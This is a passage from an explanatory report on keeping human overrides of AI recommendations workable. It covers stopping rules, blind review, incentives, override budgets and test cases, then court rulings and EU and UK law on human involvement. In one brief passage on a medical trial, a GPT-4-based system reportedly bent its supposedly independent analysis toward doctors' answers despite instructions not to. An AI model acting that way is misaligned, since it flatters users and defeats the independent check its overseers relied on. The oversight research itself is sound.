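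Rotation can also make it unclear who is responsible. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, distinguish hard information, which a manager can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower. With hard information, a successor can expose what the previous officer hid, so both have reason to work carefully. With soft information, the bank cannot tell which of them is to blame for a loan that fails after a handover, so both may put in less effort.

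An AI system changes this trade-off. Its score remains available after a handover, so the bank may think it has lost little by moving an officer. But good overrides often rest on facts missing from the system's data, such as the packaging firm's new contract, and these facts are the most likely to leave with the officer. A bank that rotates its staff therefore needs the departing officer to write down any relevant facts the score leaves out.

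### Appeal bodies and blind reviewers

An outside appeal body is further from the original decision than any colleague. In one case published by the OCC, a US bank regulator, a panel of three senior examiners from several agencies agreed with a bank that a disputed loan deserved a pass rating. When examiners first looked at the loan, the lead bank was not collecting any financial information on the borrower. Other banks that shared the loan later supplied some, and the panel took it into account. Since both the reviewers and the evidence had changed, nobody can say which led to the pass rating.

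An appeal body also has to separate whether a decision was reasonable when it was made from whether it should stand now. In another appeal to the OCC, a bank defended its rating on the basis of what it had known when it made the loan. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but a recommendation that was reasonable at first may still need to be overridden later. Appeals take time, incur legal fees, come after the decision has taken effect, and reach only the cases that someone contests. An organisation can also comply with each ruling without changing the rule that produced the contested decision, as Robodebt showed.

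A second reviewer who never sees the recommendation deals most directly with a shared preference. This reviewer's judgement stays on record, and somebody else compares it with the recommendation. This differs from asking one person to judge first and then look at the AI's answer. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who did that overrode a failing system less often than those who saw its answer from the start.

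In the earlier benefits agency example, the AI system is right in 80% of claims. A blind reviewer with independent evidence is right in 70%. Out of 1,000 claims, the two would agree on 620, and they would be right on 560 of those and wrong on 60. They would disagree on 380, with the system right in 240 and the reviewer in 140. Always siding with the reviewer would raise the number of wrong decisions from 200, with the system alone, to 300. Always siding with the system would make the review pointless.

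The benefit comes from investigating the disagreements. If an investigator settles 90% of the 380 disagreements correctly, 38 errors remain. Adding the 60 errors that nobody noticed gives 98 wrong decisions, about half as many as before. If the same investigator checked 380 claims picked at random instead, 162 decisions would be wrong. An investigator who settled less than about 63% of the disagreements correctly would add more errors than they removed.

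This requires 1,000 extra reviews and 380 investigations, so the agency might use blind review only for large claims, or for a random sample to measure how often the system is wrong. The result also depends on the reviewer having independent evidence, and the file is not independent if the caseworker had seen the score when writing it. A blind reviewer also loses the benefit of whatever the system does well. For example, the AI in the ad-review study probably pointed out some real defects that people would have missed.

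Hiding the AI's recommendation from a later reviewer is harder once the organisation has acted. An officer who reviews an existing loan knows that the bank approved it, and can guess that the model recommended it. The bank can still withhold the original score and memo, give the officer the borrower's current accounts and repayment record, and ask only for an estimate of the probability of default. Someone else can then compare the cost of ending the loan with the cost of continuing it.

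## Procedures that keep an override possible

An organisation can also keep the same people and change the rules for how they decide. It can set in advance when they must stop, control what they see first, or commit less money before they have good evidence. Each procedure changes either the personal cost, *b*, or part of the override condition, *p* × *L* > *c* + *r*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the avoidable loss, *c* is the cost of the review, and *r* is the reversal cost.

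| Procedure | What it changes | Where it acts on a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rules | Lower *b*, because the officer who stops is following a rule | Payment, monitoring |
| Judging people on process | Lowers *b* for a sound override that turns out badly | All stages |
| Decision aids and outside advice | Make a rise in *p* easier to see | Approval, payment |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Gives evidence about *p* that does not come from the system | Analysis |
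| Bonuses for correct independent work | Offset the effort in *b* | Analysis |
| Override allowances | Lower *b* up to a limit, but make each override use up part of the allowance | Analysis, supervision |
| Equal effort | Removes the extra work of disagreeing from *b* | Analysis to approval |
| Recorded doubts | Pass evidence about *p* to later reviewers | Supervision, approval |
| Test cases | Measure whether reviewers notice when *p* is high | Analysis to approval |
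| Reversible commitment | Lowers *r* and keeps *L* high | Payment |

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which an organisation must halt or reconsider a course of action. A bank lending to a manufacturing firm might decide, before it pays out any of the loan, to withhold the next instalment if the firm loses a customer worth more than 30% of its sales. The officer who later stops the payment does not have to persuade colleagues that they were wrong, because those colleagues agreed to the condition before they had a decision to defend.

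Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people respond to evidence that a project is failing. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, a set of experiments with senior executives, suggests that it matters who sets the rule. Executives who wrote their own rule when they launched a product stayed strongly committed to the product after it failed. A predetermined rule worked much better, and almost as well as bringing in a new decision-maker, but neither removed the bias completely.

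Missing a target also needs to have a consequence. In Schmidt and Calantone's experiment, managers had market-share and profit objectives from the start and saw the innovative product fall further below them at every stage, but they were still reluctant to stop it.

A rule that fixes the response in advance can also be too crude. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, describe an earlier experiment in which people planned how they would react to disappointing scores on a knowledge test. Those who had planned to switch strategy did so even when their recent results were improving, while those who had planned to think about how the strategy was going switched only when their recent results were also getting worse.

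In three experiments, Doerflinger and colleagues asked some participants to plan to "deliberate thoroughly" at a critical moment, such as when the situation looked unfavourable. These participants persisted less with a failing course of action, both in a version of Staw's investment exercise and in a card game for real money. But they had made the plan only shortly before they needed it, whereas a bank's rule has to work a year after the committee wrote it.

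A rule should therefore force a review when the evidence is ambiguous and a stop when the evidence leaves little doubt. In the five-stage loan illustration, the loss of the main customer barely justified an override at the payment stage, so it should trigger a review. If the firm filed for bankruptcy, the rule should stop the payments.

### Judging people on process

A sound override often looks like a mistake afterwards. When the manufacturing firm loses its customer, the bank gains slightly on average by withholding the money, but the firm would still have had a 75% chance of repaying. If the firm then thrives on a loan from a rival bank, a manager who judges the officer by results will conclude that the officer was wrong. Under process accountability, the manager would instead ask what the officer knew and how they weighed it.

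Simonson and Staw found that people escalated their commitment less when they had to answer for how they decided, and tended to escalate it more when they had to answer for results. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, tried to reproduce these effects in two experiments, but neither kind of accountability made a difference in either one. The first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second used stronger instructions and a larger sample.

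This leaves little experimental support for process accountability as a cure for escalation. The replication did not test minimum targets, so the evidence for them still stands, though it is old. The third technique that did well in 1992 was making bad outcomes less threatening, but Barton and colleagues found no support for a similar idea when they tested it at the engineering company.

The argument about blame is still a reason to judge overrides by what people knew at the time, but no good evidence shows that doing so will stop failing projects. Such reviews can also turn into paperwork. An officer could complete every item on a checklist for a loan that nobody seriously considered stopping. The essay *decision making and accountability*, on the discussion site LessWrong, warns of "box-checking compliance exercises" and notes that most behavioural experiments on accountability took place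 in laboratories.

### Decision aids and outside advice

*What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?* (Behrens and Ernst, 2014) reports an experiment in which 137 research and development managers worked through a stage-gate process. The managers had to either abandon a project they had chosen or continue it despite probable and growing losses. Visual decision aids and advice from a consultant each made them less likely to continue. The two together had the strongest effect, and they worked better before the product went on sale than afterwards.

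For a loan, the equivalent would be a chart of the firm's actual sales against the forecast, with the total loss so far, and a short opinion from someone outside the lending team. Both would be most useful before the bank has paid out most of the money. Including the loss fits the older entrapment experiments, in which people persisted longer when nothing showed them what they had lost.

The experiment put managers in a losing situation, so it cannot show whether the same aids would make them drop good projects. The executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* benefited little from better information, which suggests a chart alone may not be enough.

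If an AI system produces the chart or the advice, it may rely on the same data as the original recommendation and make the same mistake. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) proposes an experiment on AI as a decision aid against escalation but reports no results.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, and results from other studies are mixed.

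In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

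The effect on accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% against 96%. If these figures are exact, judging first improves overall accuracy only if

4*w* > 2(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the share of findings on which the AI is wrong. That share would have to exceed one third, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. The differences are within the margin of error, so the calculation shows only how the trade-off works.

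Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may also weaken later stages, because a supervisor cannot act on a disagreement that nobody passes on. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's answer from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. The numbers are small, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

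In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared having the AI go first with having doctors go first, in a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% on difficult cases when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, doctors did about nine points better when the AI went first. When the doctors went first, the AI also seemed to adjust its "independent" analysis to their answers, despite instructions not to.

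*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from an experiment in which 130 people tried two well-known brain teasers. Those who answered first and could then consult ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for those who could consult it straight away and 33% for those without it. The people who answered first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as those with immediate access. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment shows that people who answered first made better use of good advice. It did not test whether they would have rejected bad advice.

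Workplaces can also defeat the procedure by accident if they hide the AI's answer on the main screen but show it in the worklist. In the breast-screening programme that *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes, radiologists could see in their worklists which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and some read all of these in one batch.

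The evidence does not justify requiring every reviewer to judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. This requirement makes more sense where AI errors are common or have serious consequences, and where someone else will examine the disagreements between the reviewer and the AI.

### Paying for useful disagreement

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why a sensible person may accept advice that is worse than her own judgement. Suppose the AI is right with probability *A*, and the reviewer would be right with probability *H* if she worked out the answer herself. Working it out costs her effort worth *e*, and being right instead of wrong is worth *s* to her. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

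*A* ≥ *H* − *e* / *s*.

If avoiding the effort is worth 2 euros to her and being right is worth 20, she will accept a system that is right 75% of the time even though she would be right 84% of the time on her own. A bonus of *e* / *H*, or about 2.40 euros here, for each correct answer she works out herself removes the distortion.

The researchers tested this with 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The first group earned six pence for every correct answer. The second earned three pence, plus three more whenever they chose to work out the answer themselves and got it right. The third also earned three pence, but could get a six-pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence.

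| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus helped most on the images where human judgement was most useful, but it increased people's mental load and slowed them down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 without any bonus, so a team with a long queue might not benefit.

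The bonus on every image mostly encouraged people to choose to solve an image themselves and then enter the AI's answer. The rate was 45%, compared with 17% when there was no bonus. Some may simply have agreed with the AI, but several admitted that they did it for the money. Both bonuses also made people accept the AI's answer less often on images where the AI was better than they were.

A bank analyst has a fixed salary, and the bank may not learn for years whether her judgement was right, so it can't easily tie her pay to accuracy. It could instead give her extra time for cases where the system is unsure, if the system's confidence scores are reliable. Based on a theoretical model, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation in such cases. The analyst would then have no reason to fear an extra penalty for departing from it, but she would also lose any information it contained.

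### Overrides as a limited budget

Another approach is to give each reviewer a fixed number of overrides to use freely. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who follows a standard rule but can depart from it up to *K* times over *T* periods. In each period she sees how much good an override would do. She should use one only if this gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later.

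Suppose she has two cases left and one override. An override gains nothing when the rule is right, which is half the time, and gains 10 on average otherwise. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should use it on the first case only if it would gain at least 5 there.

How often that happens depends on how the gains are spread. If every useful override gains 10, she will use it on the first case half the time. If nine in ten useful overrides gain 2 and the tenth gains 82, the average is still 10, but she will use it on the first case only 5% of the time. Multiplying all the gains by 1,000 would change neither figure, because the value of waiting would grow by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions. It is best to save overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and to use them early and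 routinely when the gains are similar.

The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used their own judgement to place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred the usual placement rule from the data and counted departures from it as overrides. When 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the rule were 19% lower. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

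The first pattern fits the idea that people use discretion more freely when doing so has fewer drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that the second could have other causes, since households that waited over the weekend may have been in worse condition. St. Louis also had no formal budget, so the data do not show what would happen if an organisation introduced one.

A fixed override budget is weak because AI errors can come in clusters. If the system deteriorates in March, reviewers will run out of overrides just when they need more. The alleged nH Predict target would have worked like such a budget, because each extension of one patient's care would have left less room for the next. It is safer to guarantee a minimum number of overrides than to set a maximum. For example, a bank could let each analyst make ten overrides a month without written justification, and any number more with it.

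### Equal effort and recorded doubts

If reviewers have to do extra work only when they disagree with an AI recommendation, an organisation can remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason when they agree as well. If 950 of 1,000 reviews end in agreement and each reason takes three minutes, this adds about 48 hours of work. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of agreements would add about five hours.

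The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because Beck and colleagues tested the imbalance but not its removal. Fogliato and colleagues suggest almost the opposite. They would consider requiring radiologists to give written reasons, or involve a second radiologist, when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. That might prevent some careless overrides, but it would also raise *b* in the cases where an AI error does the most harm. Equal effort can also fail if staff paste the same sentence into every file or let the AI system write their reasons.

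A recorded doubt can help the next reviewer even if the first one approves the recommendation, as it helped the supervisor in the benefits agency example. The analyst's note should stay in the file unedited so that the committee can read it. It could say how likely she thinks the recommendation is to be wrong and which fact worries her most.

AI advice may leave people with no doubts to record. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) designed questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated people's willingness to say that they did not know. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors restored only part of their caution. This is a reason to ask the analyst what she is unsure about before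 she sees the recommendation, even if she does not have to decide yet.

The reasons also need to be specific. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they departed from a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and particular risk factors. That may be true, but it applies to many families, so a supervisor learns more from a fact about this family that the score leaves out. Similarly, if analysts protect themselves by recording a doubt on every loan, the committee will learn nothing from their notes.

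### Test cases with known errors

An organisation can plant wrong recommendations to test whether its reviewers would catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites the example of nuclear reactor operators, who face simulated emergencies when they renew their qualifications. It recommends counting false alarms as well as missed errors, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It also recommends testing the same people with and without their automated checker, to separate their own ability from the software's.

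A bank could run the test by following flawed files from the analyst to the committee. If the analysts stopped 40 of 100 such files, the supervisors five and the committee none, the bank would know that its later approvals added little. Someone would have to withdraw the remaining 55 before the bank paid out any money.

Few organisations seem to have done this with AI recommendations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such tests for the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies, and reports that nobody has yet run one on these reviewers or shared the results publicly.

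Good test cases are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them all, and the better ones involved deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For a loan, a tester could delete the sentence about the firm's largest customer. Small tests are also imprecise. If an analyst catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, so the results are more useful for judging a department than for ranking its staff.

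### Reversible commitment

These procedures all help people recognise or act on a bad recommendation. An organisation can also make its commitments reversible, which keeps a decision open until better evidence arrives. A bank can pay in instalments, and an agency can delay when a decision takes effect. Piloting a whole system makes its adoption easier to reverse, because an agency that has tried it on 1,000 people has at most 1,000 decisions to correct.

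Each method has its own weakness. Instalments can lead to entrapment. Delay protects people facing wrongful debts but harms those who urgently need a payment, so a benefits agency should delay refusals and collections but pay approved claims at once. A pilot is useless if the organisation has already decided to go ahead, and the Australian government expanded Robodebt despite the poor response to its pilot.

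People in the early entrapment experiments spent less when they had to choose to continue, so instalments work better if each one lapses unless someone renews the approval. This rule also lowers *b*, because an officer with doubts only has to not sign. It stops working once officers sign every renewal out of habit, and no study described here has tested it with AI recommendations.

### Which stages of the loan reopen

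In the five-stage loan illustration, the person deciding had a reason to override only at the first two stages. Suppose the bank now requires committee members to justify approvals as carefully as refusals, which cuts the personal cost of voting no from 30,000 euros to 12,000. Suppose the loan contract also requires a renewed approval for every instalment.

At the payment stage, the renewal clause lets the bank withhold money without a penalty, so *c* + *r* falls from 60,000 to 25,000. Smaller instalments mean that less money has gone out when the customer leaves, so *L* rises from 250,000 to 300,000. The clause also lowers the officer's personal cost from 40,000 to 15,000. With *p* still at 25%, the bank's gain from an override becomes 0.25 × 300,000 − 25,000 = 50,000 euros. The figures are invented, as before, and the table gives them in thousands of euros.

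| Stage | Bank's gain from an override | Personal cost | Gain after personal cost | Before the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Supervision | 22 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| 3. Approval | 15 | 12 | 3 | −15 |
| 4. Payment | 50 | 15 | 35 | −37.5 |
| 5. Monitoring | −54 | 50 | −104 | −104 |

An override becomes possible again at stages 3 and 4. The contract terms account for most of the change at stage 4. Changing only the bank's costs and the avoidable loss would still leave the officer 10,000 better off by overriding, whereas changing only the personal cost would leave the officer 12,500 worse off. An override remains impossible at stage 5 because neither procedure can recover money the firm has already spent.

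The bank must also pay for renewals on sound loans. If one loan in ten receives a warning like this, the 50,000 euro gain averages 5,000 euros per loan. With ten instalments, each renewal has to cost less than 500 euros, which allows for a check of the firm's latest accounts but not a full credit analysis. The limit falls if borrowers demand a lower interest rate because they cannot count on the money.

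### What easier overrides cost

Someone has to settle the disagreements that independent checks produce. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. Screening found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In the cohort study, human second readers corrected wrong first readings more readily when they came from the AI than when they came from another person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

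Making overrides easier may also make decisions worse. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where letting merchants override demand forecasts did harm on average. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and reviewers correct 20 of its errors but wrongly change 10 good decisions, leaving 960 right. If a new procedure leads them to correct 30 errors but wrongly change 35 good decisions, only 945 will be right. Counting only the corrected errors would make the new procedure look like an improvement.

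Discretion also means that similar people may receive different treatment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of criminal sentencing which found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice. Giving caseworkers a limited number of overrides would add another source of unfairness, because a claimant's result could depend on how many the caseworker had left. An organisation that makes overrides easier should therefore compare who receives them, counting both those that help people and those that hurt them, and check a sample of similar cases in which nobody overrode the system.

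## What the law counts as human involvement, and at which stage

Most of these procedures are optional, but the law requires organisations to involve a person in some decisions. Laws differ on which stage counts as the decision. They also differ on whether a reviewer's formal power to override is enough, or whether the organisation must show that the reviewer exercised real judgement.

Most of these rules protect individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people's data, and the EU's AI Act covers credit scoring only when the borrower is an individual. Neither would apply to the score behind the million-euro loan to the manufacturing firm, so the bank's main reasons to let staff override that score are the risk to its own money and its supervisors' expectations. The rules can apply to decisions about a consumer loan, a benefit claim or a driver's account.

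### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, limits a lender's ability to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign each refusal.

A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

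The court applied three conditions, which the law firm TLT sets out in *SCHUFA case*. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the second condition was met because software produced the score. For the third, the court relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". A score is therefore an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

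According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court also feared "a lacuna in legal protection" if the score were merely a preparatory act and only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew but would not have to explain it. The CJEU's own summary describes such scoring as prohibited in principle. The GDPR allows it only where a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

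The court looked at what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The bank's staff had the formal right to lend to OQ, but for legal purposes SCHUFA had already made the decision.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on how often banks follow the score. Suppose one bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores because its staff never look further, and another refuses the same number of such applicants out of 1,000 after examining each one's income and debts. The identical refusal rates cannot show which bank's staff deferred to the score. The second bank would need evidence of what its staff examined.

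The ruling also concerned a score that passed between two companies. Most banks in the ECB's workshops had built their scoring models in-house, so an applicant could ask the bank itself for an explanation, which would narrow the gap that worried the court. Disputes involving these banks are more likely to be about whether an employee took a meaningful part in the decision.

### What Uber had to prove

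Dutch courts faced that dispute when drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, and a specialist team investigated. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that two employees had to agree before an account could be closed. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the drivers had not contested Uber's account of the review, so the court denied them information about the algorithm.

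The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of four drivers in April 2023. Turner (2023), a barrister, quotes its finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's protocols told staff to examine facts beyond the software's output, but BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the company did not explain how staff had influenced these decisions. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

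The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

One conversation with the driver was therefore enough to count as human involvement, although two signatures and a written protocol were not. The conversation is better evidence because a driver can supply facts that the software lacks. But it does not prove that the interviewer was free to reject the software's finding. A company could interview every driver from the same script and still close every account. Figures on how often the team had cleared flagged drivers would have been more informative, although they would not show whether it had cleared the right ones.

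When a company proves that a human was involved in a decision, the person affected can also be entitled to less information about it. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the appeal rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. For those decisions, the company must disclose the main factors and their weights in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for information about an algorithm's logic although the decision was not fully automated.

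In a later case, which concerned an earlier stage, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's system had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber responded that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

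The regulator treated a temporary suspension as a decision in its own right. A reviewer who restores an account after ten days cannot return the fares lost in the meantime. If the regulator's view survives the appeal, a company cannot rely on a careful final review to excuse an automatic first step that has already cost someone income.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

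Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when no person plays a meaningful part in making it. If such a decision is significant, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person affected about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

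LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, points out that human review has two legal functions. Review before a decision is made can take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, while review afterwards is one of the safeguards those rules require. At some banks in the ECB workshops, an employee only explains decisions to customers who ask. That would come too late to count under the UK definition, which requires a person to be involved in taking the decision.

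The two functions can work against each other. If a benefits agency's system refuses a claim without human review, the claimant gets all the Article 22C safeguards. Now suppose three conscientious reviewers examine the claim first but, like the less skilled reviewers in the earlier calculation, are too inaccurate ever to have good reason to override the system. A court might well find their involvement meaningful, because they read the file and had the power to reject the system's recommendation. The claimant would then lose those safeguards and still get the system's answer. Other rights of appeal may remain, particularly against a public body.

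Parliament did not spell out in detail what "meaningful" requires. The UK data protection regulator published draft guidance on the new provisions, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March. Under Article 22D, in the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, ministers may also make regulations describing cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. If ministers listed formal steps, such as a signature by a trained official, the test could come to depend on the procedure on paper rather than on what reviewers do.

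*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended part of the Data Protection Act, sets parallel rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies, under which a decision is significant only if it has adverse effects. These bodies can also set aside the safeguards for limited reasons such as national security. When they do, someone must reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable after it is taken, according to a government business guide, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The person therefore becomes involved only after the decision has been made, when it may already be harder to override.

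British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. Whether a credit agency's score can itself be the decision under Article 22A is therefore unsettled.

### Whether an official must check the system

Even when an official takes a meaningful part in a decision, a separate body of UK law applies to public authorities. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation may have to inquire into the system as well as the case.

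The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a few months while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary judged this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous plan to abolish selection. He lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils without their help.

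An official who accepts a risk score without knowing how reliable it is resembles a minister who accepts a warning without finding out what it implies. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is needed would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

Suppose a benefits system makes the right yes-or-no recommendation in 80% of claims overall but only 50% of claims from self-employed people. For a self-employed claimant, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss, but an official who knows only the overall figure would give it far too much weight. On Huq's argument, the authority's failure to look for such a difference could make its decision unlawful, even if the official read every page of the claim.

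The duty is weaker than this example may suggest. Huq explains that the authority chooses what inquiries to make, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient, not merely because further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because heavy reliance on a system makes information about its reliability central to a rational decision. No court appears to have settled the point. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on where judicial review is suited to AI and where it is not yet.

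The duty could still improve the early stages of a multi-stage decision. One official with forty files cannot test a model, but the authority can test it once and share the results with everyone. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend decisions if they cannot explain the origin and quality of key inputs.

The duty has less effect at later stages. Claimants must normally seek judicial review within three months, and the court usually sends an unlawful decision back instead of replacing it. The court must also refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same if the authority had acted lawfully, except in cases of exceptional public interest. An authority that failed to check a system might therefore face no consequences in the many cases where the system was right.

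### What the AI Act requires of systems and their users

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system before anyone uses it on a case. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

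- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the maker's instructions and to monitor how the system works. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, even if a person made the final decision. This fills part of the gap that Metikoš criticised in the draft.

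Article 14 has one rule about successive human checks. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who simply trusts the first adds no information. The Act has no similar rule for decisions about loans, jobs or benefits.

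These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. After the 2026 amendments, most global companies have until December 2027 to comply, according to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026). Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on human involvement in these decisions.

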